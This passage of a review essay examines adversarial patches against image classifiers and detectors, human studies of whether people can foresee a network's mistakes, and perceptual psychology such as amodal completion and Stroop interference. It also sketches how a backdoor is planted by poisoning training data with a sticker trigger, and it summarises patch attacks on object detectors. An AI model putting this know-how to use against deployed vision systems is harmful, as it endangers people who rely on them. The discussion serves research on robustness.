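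*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, it isn't surprising that patches sometimes contain fur and eyes.

### Why patches need a separate account

The relabelling argument depends on the perturbations being small. A small change leaves the robust features pointing to the original class, so Ilyas and colleagues can infer that non-robust features produced the new label. A patch can add a complete eye or a traffic light, which no faint perturbation could do. So when a patch changes the label, the cause may be a feature that is robust by their definition.

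Whether a feature is robust also depends on which changes Δ(x) contains. In an invented example that ignores the rescaling, a feature averages a texture score over 100 squares of a picture, and each square scores 0.5 for the right class on a scale from −1 to 1. A faint perturbation that lowers every score by 0.6 leaves an average of −0.1, so the feature now favours the wrong class. A patch that covers five squares and lowers their scores to −1 leaves an average of 0.425, so the feature is robust to this patch but not to the faint perturbation. If the scores had no lower limit, the patch could also make the feature favour the wrong class.

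If a feature records the best match for an eye anywhere in the picture, faint noise might hardly affect it, but a single patch with an eye on it could push it to its maximum. So a model can resist small perturbations and still be easy to mislead with a patch, as Wu and colleagues found with their glasses and stickers.

Repeating the relabelling experiment with patches would be hard. If researchers pasted the same toaster sticker into thousands of pictures and labelled them all "toaster", a new network could learn to recognise the sticker without learning to recognise real toasters. They would need to use many different patches for each class and test the network on ordinary photographs. If it recognised real toasters, the patches would have to contain something that predicts toasters in general.

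### Artefacts that carry information

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that classifiers use predictive patterns that people can't recognise, but asks what these patterns are. They might be real properties of objects that only an "alien" kind of perception can pick up, or artefacts of the way a system records or processes the world.

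An artefact can still be informative. Buckner's examples are lens flare and the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples beside a sharp edge when a limited number of smooth waves represent it. Flare comes from light scattering inside the camera, so it isn't part of the scene. But it often means the camera was pointing towards the sun, so it is decent evidence that the photograph was taken outdoors. Buckner notes that scientists usually regard such artefacts as obstacles to theorising, even when they help with prediction.

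Buckner connects the question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald people have examined so far is green. It is also "grue", which Buckner explains as green before some future time and blue after it. Both descriptions fit the past equally well, but people expect only "green" to hold in future. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. A neural network doesn't have that history, so it may generalise from properties that would never occur to a person. Some of these properties might serve science better than familiar ones, so Buckner wants a theory that separates artefacts from discoveries.

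Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to humans. The formulas above don't require this, since they depend on people only through the choice of Δ(x). The difference matters for visible cues, because everyone understands what a traffic light is, yet a network can still count it as evidence for "fly". The puzzle with such cues is what the network infers from them.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner notes that apparently meaningless swatches added to ordinary images got past defences that had worked against faint perturbations. Blurring or denoising a picture can destroy a faint pattern but will leave a large sticker mostly intact.

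One way to look for artefacts is to try a patch on a very different network, where a pattern that comes from one network's design should lose its effect. The results are mixed, because how well a patch transfers depends on the models used to make it. This test can't catch every artefact, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same quirks from them.

### Accidental and planted cues

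A visible cue can influence a classifier even if nobody designed it to. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that surgical markings on the skin raised a classifier's melanoma scores. Doctors probably draw such marks more often beside moles that worry them. If so, the ink would predict melanoma in a collection of medical photographs, even though it isn't a feature of the disease.

An ink mark is also easy to see, and a faint perturbation would not make it disappear. It could therefore be a useful and robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define those terms, and still be the wrong kind of evidence for a diagnosis. A dermatologist knows that somebody drew the mark and can disregard it. The classifier has only the pictures and their labels, so if ink and melanoma usually appear together, training does not reward it for separating them.

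Skin markings, like the cats in cartons and the fingers that BagNets associated with tench, are ordinary parts of photographs. This case therefore also answers the possible objection that patches are too unnatural to show how a model treats ordinary pictures.

An attacker can also plant a cue by tampering with the training data. Suppose the attacker adds the same small yellow sticker to some pictures of stop signs and labels those pictures "speed limit". A classifier trained on them may learn that the sticker means "speed limit" while still reading clean stop signs correctly. Researchers call this a backdoor or trojan, and the sticker is its trigger. Unlike the designer of the toaster sticker, this attacker can choose almost any pattern and let training adjust the model to it. The trigger doesn't have to resemble the target class, because the model learns to associate the two from the false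 labels.

Backdoors are useful for testing methods meant to reveal a network's associations, because whoever planted the trigger knows the right answer. Casper and colleagues compared their automated search with eight other tools by how well each helped people identify planted triggers. The automated search and the patches made with an image generator did best overall, and combinations of tools helped more than any single one. So people can sometimes tell from such images which visible cue a network relies on, at least when someone has planted a strong one.

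## Can people tell what the model will see in a patch?

The people who identified planted triggers had images from tools built to reveal them. Someone looking at a road sign with an odd sticker on it has no such images. To foresee a model's mistake, they would have to notice the sticker, suspect that it could mislead a model and work out which label the model would give.

### Noticing a patch

People easily notice conspicuous patches, at least when they are looking for them. In *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020) asked people to mark the images in which they detected a synthetic patch, and collected 102 answer sheets. People marked 93.6% of the images with Brown and colleagues' 2017 patch, 37.0% of those with patches that Luo and colleagues had designed to match their surroundings, and 12.2% of natural images, which had no patch.

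The false alarms on natural images suggest that some of the other marks were guesses too. Suppose people really notice a patch in a share s of the images, and mark the rest as often as they mark natural ones. Then

share marked = s + (1 − s) × 0.12

which gives an s of about 93% for the 2017 patch but only 28% for the blended ones. In a follow-up, *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021), the same researchers note that nonsensical patterns give observers a clue.

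In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) showed 130 people one altered image at a time and asked whether it was "natural and realistic", without mentioning patches. People said yes to 19.0% of images with a 2017-style patch, 77.3% of those with a faint perturbation and 80.7% of those with the researchers' own camouflaged patterns. The 2017-style patch clearly made images look less natural, but the paper gives no score for unaltered photographs, so it isn't clear how much the faint perturbations did.

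Both studies measured suspicion, and neither team asked people what the object was or what a classifier would call it. Someone can call a photograph of a backpack unnatural because a garish disc covers part of it, and still have no doubt that it shows a backpack. The detection rates are probably also higher than they would be on the street, because people who know they are in a test look more carefully. In the trial of the blended *IAP* patches, a few people said that both pictures in a pair were altered, which the team attributed to suspicion that built up over repeated comparisons.

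### Guessing the model's answer

Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess the label a machine had given each picture. They told participants that the machine could identify what is in a picture but sometimes gave surprising answers, and that they had collected the pictures that caused those answers.

Zhou and Firestone's sixth experiment used LaVAN patches, the small squares of pattern that Karmon and colleagues put in a corner of a photograph. They obtained 22 patched photographs that Inception-v3 had assigned to the target class with more than 75% confidence. The network had classified a daisy as a jaguar, for example, and a subway train as a milk can. For each photograph, participants chose between the network's label and a label drawn at random from the other pictures in the set. Five ordinary photographs illustrated each label.

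The researchers excluded people who didn't finish or who typically answered in under a second, which left 195 of the original 200. Of these, 87% chose the network's label more often than guessing would predict (95% confidence interval 82.5% to 91.9%). For all 22 photographs, more people chose the network's label than the random one. The confidence interval for that result is wider, from 84.6% to 100%, because there were only 22 photographs.

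Their seventh experiment used 106 computer models of everyday objects with misleading textures, such as an orange that Inception-v3 labels "power drill". The models were based on ten kinds of object, and the network had given each one the wrong label with over 95% confidence from at least three viewpoints. Each participant saw three views of 53 of the objects and again chose between two illustrated labels. Agreement with the network was above chance for 83% of the 368 participants and 78% of the objects. The texture covers the object itself, so this is a less direct test of how people interpret a patch.

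From these and similar results, Zhou and Firestone propose what they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. They expect an attack to tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class, provided that

- the noise is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye;
- the adversarial image is robust and transferable, so it survives changes of view and works on other models;
- the attacked system recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

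The second and third conditions arguably exclude the black and white stickers on the stop sign. The stickers had no clear effect on two widely used detectors, and the network they did fool could only tell 17 kinds of sign apart. Without those conditions, the stickers would look like a counterexample, because they were plainly visible and worked from many distances and angles but don't resemble a speed limit sign. A designer can also deliberately avoid a resemblance, as Casper and colleagues did when they made patches that looked like one thing and triggered the label of another. The conjecture is most plausible for patches whose designers didn't care how the patches looked.

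### How strong the agreement was

The percentages above count people and pictures, not answers. A participant who agreed with the network on 27 of 53 objects counts as above chance, just like one who agreed on all 53. Dujmović and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data, which Zhou and Firestone had made public, and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network:

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
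|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a LaVAN patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

A small advantage is enough to put most people above chance. On the textured objects, the average participant agreed with the network on about 32 of 53, where random guessing would give 26 or 27. If every participant had a 59.6% chance of agreeing on each object, independently of the others, about 92% of participants would agree with the network on more than half of the objects. People did considerably better on patches, though they still picked the random label about a quarter of the time.

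Firestone defended the original measure in a signed review, which the journal eLife published alongside the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He argues that if someone calls a diet totally ineffective, it is fair to reply that 95% of the dieters lost some weight, even if they didn't lose much. He and Zhou had been answering a similarly absolute claim, that some adversarial images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Dujmović and colleagues reply that the researchers who wrote those words had claimed only that such images were possible. They add that Zhou and Firestone went beyond a modest rebuttal, for example by calling human intuition a potentially "surprisingly reliable guide" to machine errors.

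The diet argument is a sound answer to the claim that the images are "totally unrecognizable". But whether people could warn of a model's mistakes depends on how often they are right, and the average is a better measure of that.

### Changing the labels and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments of their own, all using "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or coloured noise that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. They didn't test patches or textured objects.

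They suspected that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when they replaced random wrong labels with labels for things that shared a visible feature with the pattern. Firestone calls this close to "double-dipping", because the experimenters used their own human vision to pick labels that seemed to fit the pattern, and then found that other people thought the labels fit too. He adds that he and Zhou never claimed that people would rank the network's label first out of 1,000. The network did rank it first, however, with near-total confidence.

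In the next experiment, one group of 100 people looked at five patterns for each of ten categories and picked the most and least typical. New participants then labelled either the most typical patterns or the least typical, choosing from four options. Agreement with the network was well above the 25% expected from guessing for the most typical patterns and below 25% for the least typical, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers had chosen the patterns themselves in an earlier version of this experiment. They added the independent vote after reviewers questioned that choice, and the result held.

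Agreement also varied widely between pictures, which the average doesn't show. *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), a conference paper on some of the same work, reports that agreement on ten regular patterns ranged from 5% to 59%, with 10% expected from guessing. Participants' ratings of their own confidence were far below the network's 99.6%.

Agreement disappeared for noise images that the researchers generated themselves. People saw three of these images beside five real photographs of the target class and had to say which of the three contained the object. They did no better than chance overall, and no individual image scored significantly above chance.

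The last experiment bears most directly on the conjecture, because it used images that transfer between models. The researchers selected 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. When the wrong options were random labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance. When the researchers chose the wrong options themselves, helped by suggestions from 20 other people, agreement fell below 25%. Two randomly chosen networks would agree on one of these patterns more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person would agree only about 10% of the time. So transfer between networks did not make these patterns more meaningful to people. This is evidence against the conjecture, but it isn't decisive. The researchers didn't check whether the patterns were also robust to changes of view, and some of the ten networks are much less accurate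 than people.

### What carries over to patches

The objection to random labels very likely applies to patches too. Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes and rough outlines in many of their patches. Someone who notices spotted fur in the corner of a daisy photograph can choose "jaguar" over "milk can", but may not be able to choose it over "leopard" or "cheetah", which are also ImageNet labels. Neither team tested a choice between such similar labels with a patch. The example photographs made the task easier still, because participants could match the colours and textures in the patch to those in the photographs without knowing how a classifier works.

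The objection about the choice of pictures is weaker here, because agreement was above chance for all 22 patched photographs, whereas agreement on the abstract patterns came largely from some of the pictures. Still, the photographs all came from one attack on one network, and all of them had misled it with high confidence. The noise experiment shows that a network can be fully confident about a visible pattern that gives people no clue to its answer. Some patches may be like that, especially those made to work in only one picture.

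Neither team tested a printed sticker. Zhou and Firestone's remark about the toaster sticker was informal, and so was their suspicion that people could decipher similar attacks. The evidence on patches therefore comes from one experiment with digital images. It shows that people could see something in these patches that fitted the network's label better than a random alternative.

### From two labels to a forecast

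Choosing between two labels is much easier than predicting a label unprompted. Imagine someone who can rule out some labels as absurd for a given patch but can't choose among the rest. If they can rule out a share r of the random labels, they will pick the network's label with a probability of

r + (1 − r)/2

This equals the observed 73.5% when r is 47%. Such a person would still have about 530 candidates left if choosing from all of ImageNet's labels. But the same score could come from someone who immediately recognises the target in 47% of the pictures and guesses at random on the rest. That person could name the network's label nearly half the time without being given options.

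The abstract patterns help decide between these two possibilities, because people labelled the same 48 patterns with two options and with 48. With two options they scored 74.2%, close to the score for patches. If people had recognised the target in about half the patterns, they would have agreed with the network about 49% of the time with 48 options. If they could only rule out about half the labels, they would have agreed about 4% of the time. They actually agreed 10.1% of the time, which is much closer to the figure expected if they were only ruling out labels.

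Firestone notes that people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read 48 labels, so the figure may understate their ability. The network's label was also among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance. But none of the 335 people given 48 options agreed with the network on half or more of the patterns. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the patched photographs, and it could be higher if patches show parts of their targets more clearly than these patterns do.

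Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably couldn't identify the target classes without some idea of the options, but they reply that real situations often supply one. Someone who sees strange marks on the number of a speed limit sign, for example, has only a few other numbers to consider. Zhou and Firestone's experiment with altered digits resembles this case, since participants had to pick the network's answer from the nine other digits. They were right 16% of the time, five percentage points better than guessing. The task was hard even with this short list of options, though the digits were altered by changing pixels, not by adding stickers.

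Practice might help people anticipate a network's answers. When participants matched eight noise images to eight labels, they became more accurate from the first trial to the last, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that people could learn this skill. However, all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so participants may also have improved by ruling out images they had already used.

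Zhou and Firestone told people that the machine's answer was surprising before asking them to guess it. Neither they nor Dujmović and colleagues asked anyone to predict whether a model would make a mistake, which someone checking a road sign would need to know. Whether it does depends on the model as well as the patch. The ten published patches discussed earlier often produced their target label with SqueezeNet but almost never with ViT-B/16. So someone might correctly see a plate or a banana in a patch and still be unable to tell whether a particular model will be fooled. Testing whether people can predict this would mean mixing patches that fool a given model with patches that don't, and asking people to tell them apart.

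### Naming the object with a patch in view

For the abstract patterns, people's own labels matched the network's about as often as their predictions did. When Zhou and Firestone asked a new group to say what each pattern was, using the same 48 labels, average agreement with the network was 10.0%, compared with 10.1% for the group that tried to predict its answers. Responses to the two tasks should differ more for a patched photograph, because a person can think that the network labeled a flower "jaguar" and still call it a daisy.

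A search of arXiv found no study that measured how accurately and quickly people name the main object in a picture, or read a sign, with and without a patch. The assumption that people still see the banana, however safe, therefore seems untested. Without response times, we also can't tell whether the sticker has no effect on people's judgement or a small one that they overcome.

The closest experiment used faint perturbations of the whole image. Elsayed and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), showed people pictures for around 70 milliseconds. Most participants chose the right class less often when the picture had been perturbed towards a wrong one, even though the right class was an option. Dujmović and colleagues put the drop in accuracy at less than 10%. Participants also took longer on average to respond to these pictures,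 but the difference was statistically significant in only two comparisons.

Any noise might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognize, so Elsayed and colleagues included a control in which they flipped the perturbation before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its relationship to the image. Most people were more accurate with the flipped version, so the particular pattern mattered as well as the amount of noise. An experiment on patches would need a similar control, such as a patch of the same size aimed at a different class. If a toaster patch and a "volcano" patch slowed people down equally when choosing between "banana" and "toaster", the cause would be distraction. If the toaster patch slowed them more, or made them answer "toaster" more often, they would be treating it as some evidence of a toaster.

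## Why do people leave the sticker out of their judgement?

People looking at the banana photograph presumably say "banana" because the fruit is in plain view, but that does not explain why the sticker does not change their answer. Psychologists have studied several abilities that could explain this. Their experiments used simple shapes, stories about animals and household objects, so applying the findings to adversarial patches is an inference.

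### Seeing the sticker as a separate thing

If a green square covers part of a red circle, people see a whole circle behind a square rather than a red shape with a piece missing, as *Pacman in the sky with shadows* illustrates. Psychologists call this amodal completion. According to the review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, "amodal" means that people don't see the hidden part, though they take the object to continue behind whatever covers it.

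*A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* describes an experiment in which people look for a notched circle among whole circles. The notched circle normally "pops out", but it is harder to find when another shape seems to cover the missing part, because people then see one more whole circle. They would do better if they saw only the visible fragment, so completing the circle isn't just a strategy they choose because it helps.

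One cue for completion is a T-junction, where the edge of one shape stops at the edge of another. The black and white stickers on the stop sign would create T-junctions wherever they cut across a letter or the sign's border, so people could see the letter as continuing under the sticker and the colours as belonging only to the sticker. In the banana photograph, the sticker lies beside the fruit, so there is nothing to complete, but the sticker's outline still separates its pattern from the banana.

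Seeing objects this way may not require much knowledge. *Pacman in the sky with shadows* cites evidence of completion in human infants, some birds and a chimpanzee that matched a partly covered rectangle to a whole one. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports that people may even complete a shape symmetrically when they have just seen the uncovered object and remember that it looks different. According to *Amodal completion across the brain*, it is still uncertain how much knowledge contributes in other cases.

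People also need time to mentally complete a partly covered object. *Amodal completion across the brain* describes a brain-imaging study in which early visual areas represented only the visible parts of the object for the first 100 milliseconds, and the completed object after 250 milliseconds. Findings from other studies conflict on whether these areas are involved in completion. But *Amodal Completion of a Target Template Enhances Attentional Guidance in Visual Search* notes that visual search experiments also suggest that completion requires enough viewing time. If so, a sticker that covers part of an object might affect people more in a very brief glimpse than when they have unlimited time to look.

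Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that lacking such abilities makes networks easier to mislead. They point out that a typical image classifier represents the objects in a scene and their three-dimensional structure only implicitly, if at all. They cite evidence that networks become more robust when they separate objects from the background, represent depth or encode each object separately.

But seeing the sticker as a separate object can't be the whole explanation, because people often use one object as evidence about another. A desk makes it more likely that the blurred shape on top of it is a keyboard, even though the two are separate objects. To leave the sticker out, people must also judge that it is irrelevant to what the fruit is.

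### Knowing which changes matter

In 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil published a study of what children think happens to a thing when its appearance changes. In one of his stories, as retold by the science video publisher JoVE, a raccoon is made to look exactly like a skunk and given implanted glands that make it smell like one. Keil asked children whether it was now a raccoon or a skunk. He also told them stories about artefacts, such as a tyre made into a shoe.

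Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated Keil's average scores from his graphs and repeated the study with new pictures. Asplin adapted three of the four stories about familiar animals and plants from Keil's and wrote new stories about artefacts. An answer scored 1 if the person thought the thing had become something else, 2 if they were unsure, and 3 if they thought it was still what it had been. The table gives Asplin's results for familiar animals and plants, based on people's final answers.

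| Study | Average age | Animals and plants | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil | 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Keil | 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Keil | 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Asplin | 7 years 2 months | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Asplin | 10 years 2 months | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Asplin | Adults | 1.78 | 1.00 |

In both studies, older participants were more likely to say that an animal or plant was still the same kind of thing. But Keil's nine-year-olds nearly always thought the raccoon was still a raccoon, while Asplin's adults leaned slightly, on average, towards saying that it had changed. Asplin had only 15 people in each age group, but the gap between the studies is too large to dismiss as noise.

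The interviews may explain much of the difference between Keil's results and Asplin's. Keil's interviewers knew what the study was meant to show, challenged children's answers, and often told them what kind of parents or babies the animal had. Asplin's interviewer didn't know the hypotheses and followed a fixed script. Asplin suggests that Keil's questioning may have made children think harder or led them towards the expected answer.

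People gave more weight to an animal's origins when Asplin asked what its babies would be. Adults scored 2.27 here. Eight of the 45 participants consistently said that the animal had become the new kind but would have babies of the old kind. So people can know that surgery doesn't change an animal's biology and still name the animal by its looks.

A sticker is a much smaller change than surgery. Keil also told younger children about animals that were only wearing a costume. Asplin reports that three-year-olds understood that the animal underneath was still the same, but two-year-olds did not. A patch is more like a costume than surgery, especially in the case of Sharif and colleagues' printed eyeglass frames, because people know that the wearer can take the glasses off.

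Adults do use appearance when they decide what something is. In *Feature integration in natural language concepts*, Hampton, Storms and colleagues varied several properties of plants and creatures and recorded how often people put them in familiar categories. Appearance and behaviour mattered about as much as an inner biological function or the appearance and behaviour of the offspring. So people probably disregard a sticker because they know that it comes from outside and doesn't affect what it is stuck to, not because they believe that looks don't matter.

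This knowledge also seems to depend on the kind of object. Asplin cites an example from Medin and Shoben in which people regard a straightened banana as still a banana, but a straightened boomerang as a stick. In Asplin's own study, all 45 participants finally decided that each of four altered artefacts had become something else; for example, an umbrella had become a flag. A stop sign is also an artefact, so Keil's results for animals can't explain why people still treat it as a stop sign with stickers on it.

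### Knowing what a sign is for

A stop sign means "stop" because a road authority put it there and drivers share a rule about what such signs require. Someone who sticks black and white rectangles on it has no authority to change that rule. People who recognise the rectangles as vandalism therefore have a reason to ignore them when they read the sign, even if they have never seen that pattern before.

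In related work on how people name artefacts, Hampton and colleagues found that an object's current function mattered more than either its originally intended function or its current appearance. This contrasts with a view described in *Feature Integration*, a manuscript version of Hampton's paper with Storms, that an object may be a chair because its designer intended it to serve as one.

This fits the stop sign fairly well. The stickers change how it looks, but drivers can still use it as a stop sign, whereas Asplin's umbrella could no longer keep anyone dry. The result gives less support to the idea that people rely on who made something and why. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiment was about what people call artefacts, and a sign can keep its name without having any authority. For example, a stop sign on a bedroom wall is still called a stop sign, though nobody has to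 stop at it.

Convention can only protect people who notice the tampering. If a vandal repainted the number on a speed limit sign so neatly that it looked official, drivers would probably believe the new number. The rectangles on the stop sign don't look official, and they don't give a different instruction.

Eykholt and colleagues relied on this kind of familiarity when they designed their stickers to look like graffiti, which they expected to "hide in the human psyche". As an example, they showed a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign, which they thought most people would not find suspicious. But their paper reports tests only on classifiers, not people.

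They assume both that people won't be suspicious of the stickers and that people will still read the sign correctly. These claims need separate tests. One driver might find the stickers very strange but still stop, while another might think nothing of them but take slightly longer to read the sign. In Duan and colleagues' survey, people judged whether images with camouflaged patterns looked natural, which is relevant to suspicion but doesn't show whether people would read a sign correctly.

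### A cue can slow an answer without changing it

Saying that people "disregard" a sticker could mean that it doesn't change their answer or that it doesn't affect them at all. Experiments on interference show why the difference matters.

People who see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink colour usually get it right, but the word slows them down. This is called the Stroop effect. In the psychologist John Ridley Stroop's 1935 experiment, students took an average of 110 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 such words and 63 seconds to name the colours of 100 squares, a difference of almost half a second per word. In modern versions that show one word at a time on a screen, the delay is usually smaller, often around a tenth of a second.

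In picture-word interference, which is closer to the banana photograph, people name a drawing with an irrelevant word printed on it. If the drawing shows a banana, they still say "banana", but they typically take a few tens of milliseconds longer when the word is "apple" than when it is an unrelated word such as "chair". The delay depends on what the word means, so people must have processed its meaning even though they didn't need it for the task.

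A toaster sticker might cause similar interference in someone who notices that it resembles a toaster. The effect could well be smaller, because adults read words automatically after years of practice, and the sticker's swirl of colours contains no words. Toasters and bananas also belong to different categories, and interference tends to be stronger within a category.

People in these tasks give the irrelevant cue little or no weight as evidence, since it rarely changes their answers, but they still process it. The same may be true of patches. If a sticker delayed someone naming fruit by 50 milliseconds, the delay would hardly matter to them, but it would show that the sticker had affected how they reached the answer.

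### Changes with no edge

Altered images can also change people's choices, at least slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues tested this by giving people a choice between two wrong answers. For example, they might briefly show an aeroplane, altered so that classifiers would label it "dog", and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. In all three groups of categories tested, people chose the label targeted by the alteration more than half the time. Merely making the picture harder to see would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

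The first experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also used brief exposures and found that perturbations increased people's errors. It had the same number of participants (38), perturbation size and category pairs as the 2018 experiment, so it probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The later experiments had no time limit, and nearly 400 people took part in each. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to pick the one that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. People chose differently from the same pair depending on the question, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

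The weakest perturbation changed each colour value by no more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People made the choice it favoured 52% of the time, while a model the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattentive answers pull the human figure towards 50%, but they consider this a minor factor.

The bias appeared even though people could still tell what the photographs showed. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, people made relatively few errors even with a perturbation eight times as strong. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices between the two pictures were arbitrary. A cue can therefore influence people's forced choices without their knowing it and without changing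 what they would call the object.

These results don't carry over directly to patches, because the perturbations covered the whole picture, including the object itself. Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed that the perturbations in the 2018 images strengthened some edges, broke up others and changed textures. Unlike a sticker, such a change has no outline of its own, so people can't see it as a separate thing lying on the object and have no reason to think that somebody put it there.

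Researchers could test how much it helps to see the sticker as separate from the banana by showing people the same pattern both as a sticker with a visible edge and shadow and as markings on the banana's skin. If people name the banana more slowly only when the pattern looks like part of the skin, separating the sticker from the fruit probably protects them. Telling half the participants that the markings are paint would then show whether knowing where a pattern came from also helps.

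## Is the model only answering a different question?

VGG16 has to give the whole table one label, so "toaster" may be its label for the item that stands out most. In that case, the network hasn't mistaken the banana for a toaster.

Brown and colleagues had this in mind when they predicted that an object detector would label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the picture. Lee and Kolter (2019) raise the same doubt in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*. They write that, to some extent, the attack just puts a high-confidence "deep net toaster" into the picture, which overrides the other classes.

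### Looking like a toaster without being one

Zhou and Firestone's distinction between looking like something and being it may explain why the network would call a sticker a toaster. People can see that a snakeskin shoe looks like a snake without thinking that it is one, but a classifier can only output whichever of its labels fits best.

Together, these two points make a serious objection. The classifier may pick out the most conspicuous item and give it the nearest available label, and a person following the same rules might also answer "toaster". We could then learn about the rules from the photograph, but nothing about what the network uses as evidence.

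Firestone gives a general reason to take such objections seriously. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge. Babies, for example, know something about falling objects. When psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They still drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands.

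Removing such obstacles can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar. In Firestone's example from machine vision, nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. People and networks both chose between two answers, and the limits of human eyesight couldn't explain the result, because the people did better. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million.

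If VGG16's error is only a performance error, a better way of answering should remove it. Firestone suggests comparing ranked lists. One person might call Michelangelo's *David* "man" and another "marble", although each would have given the other's answer second. A network that ranked "banana" just behind "toaster" would fit the same pattern. An even better test would use a model that can report both things.

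### A toaster that loses to a sticker

The objection already fits the banana photograph poorly. Brown and colleagues found that a picture of a real toaster worked far less well than the sticker. The picture should have worked at least as well if the network names whatever stands out and looks most like one of its labels.

People might well agree that the garish sticker is the most eye-catching thing on the table, but presumably not that it looks more like a toaster than a photograph of a toaster does. A defender of the objection can reply that the network has its own ranking of what stands out and what resembles a toaster. That is probably true, but a defender who says so has conceded the main point, because a network that ranks the sticker above a real toaster is using different evidence for "toaster" than people do. The single-label rule doesn't explain where that difference comes from.

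### Pictures with only one thing to report

The classifiers that misread the stop sign received pictures cropped to the sign, and "Stop" was one of the possible labels. The few black and white rectangles on the sign were not a second sign that the classifiers could have been labeling instead.

The lack of other answers may still have played a small part. In the closest laboratory photograph, "Speed Limit 45" scored only slightly higher than "Stop", so a model that could answer "unsure" might have done so. This explanation is less plausible for the photographs in which the network was much more confident.

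The objection is even weaker for the printed eyeglass frames. "Whose face is this?" has one right answer, and the wearers were among the people the networks could identify. The glasses aren't a person, so they can't be another correct answer. The tests also used a confidence threshold as a crude way to reject a face as unknown, and two of the six impersonations still succeeded in every photograph.

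### A model that can report everything

An object detector doesn't have to choose between the banana and the sticker. Lee and Kolter tested YOLOv3, which divides a picture into a grid and proposes several boxes for each cell. Each box gets one score for whether it contains any object and others for what the object is.

They set no target class and searched for the patch that most increased the detector's ordinary training loss, averaged over photographs and over the patch's position, size, tilt and brightness. This loss rises most when the detector misses objects that are there. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel-wide picture and covered about 4% to 8% of its area.

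The measure was again mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, and averages the result over all classes. It depends on how confident a detection must be before it counts, so Lee and Kolter used three cut-offs:

| Confidence cut-off | mAP without a patch | With DPatch | With Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
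| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

DPatch, an earlier method, trains a patch to make the detector report an object where the patch is. Lee and Kolter found that, as Brown and colleagues predicted, detectors often reported this object with high confidence while still finding everything else. They also describe DPatch as only marginally better than a random image when its colours stay within the displayable range. The prediction therefore seems right for patches meant to be recognised as an object, but wrong for patches meant to make other objects disappear.

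These figures have two weaknesses. First, the patches were at random positions, so they sometimes covered part of an object. This can't account for most of the drop, because DPatch did much less damage. Second, mAP falls when a detector draws many false boxes, even if it still finds the real objects, and Lee and Kolter's patch attracted most of the proposed boxes.

The patch also worked when printed on ordinary paper and held in front of a webcam, where it suppressed the detection of objects that it didn't touch, including moving ones. It had less effect on objects farther from it, and it had to be larger to work from the side of the picture. It failed to hide objects detected with sufficiently high confidence.

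Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, addressed both weaknesses. They fixed a patch in the top left corner, where it covered less than 6% of the picture, and used only pictures where no object of the attacked category overlapped it. They also ignored false detections on the patch itself, so it couldn't lower the score just by being detected as an object. With a new patch for each picture, the mAP of an older detector, YOLOv2, fell from 76.0% to 55.4%. A white square, random noise and a picture of an ordinary object each left it between 75.9% and 76.3%.

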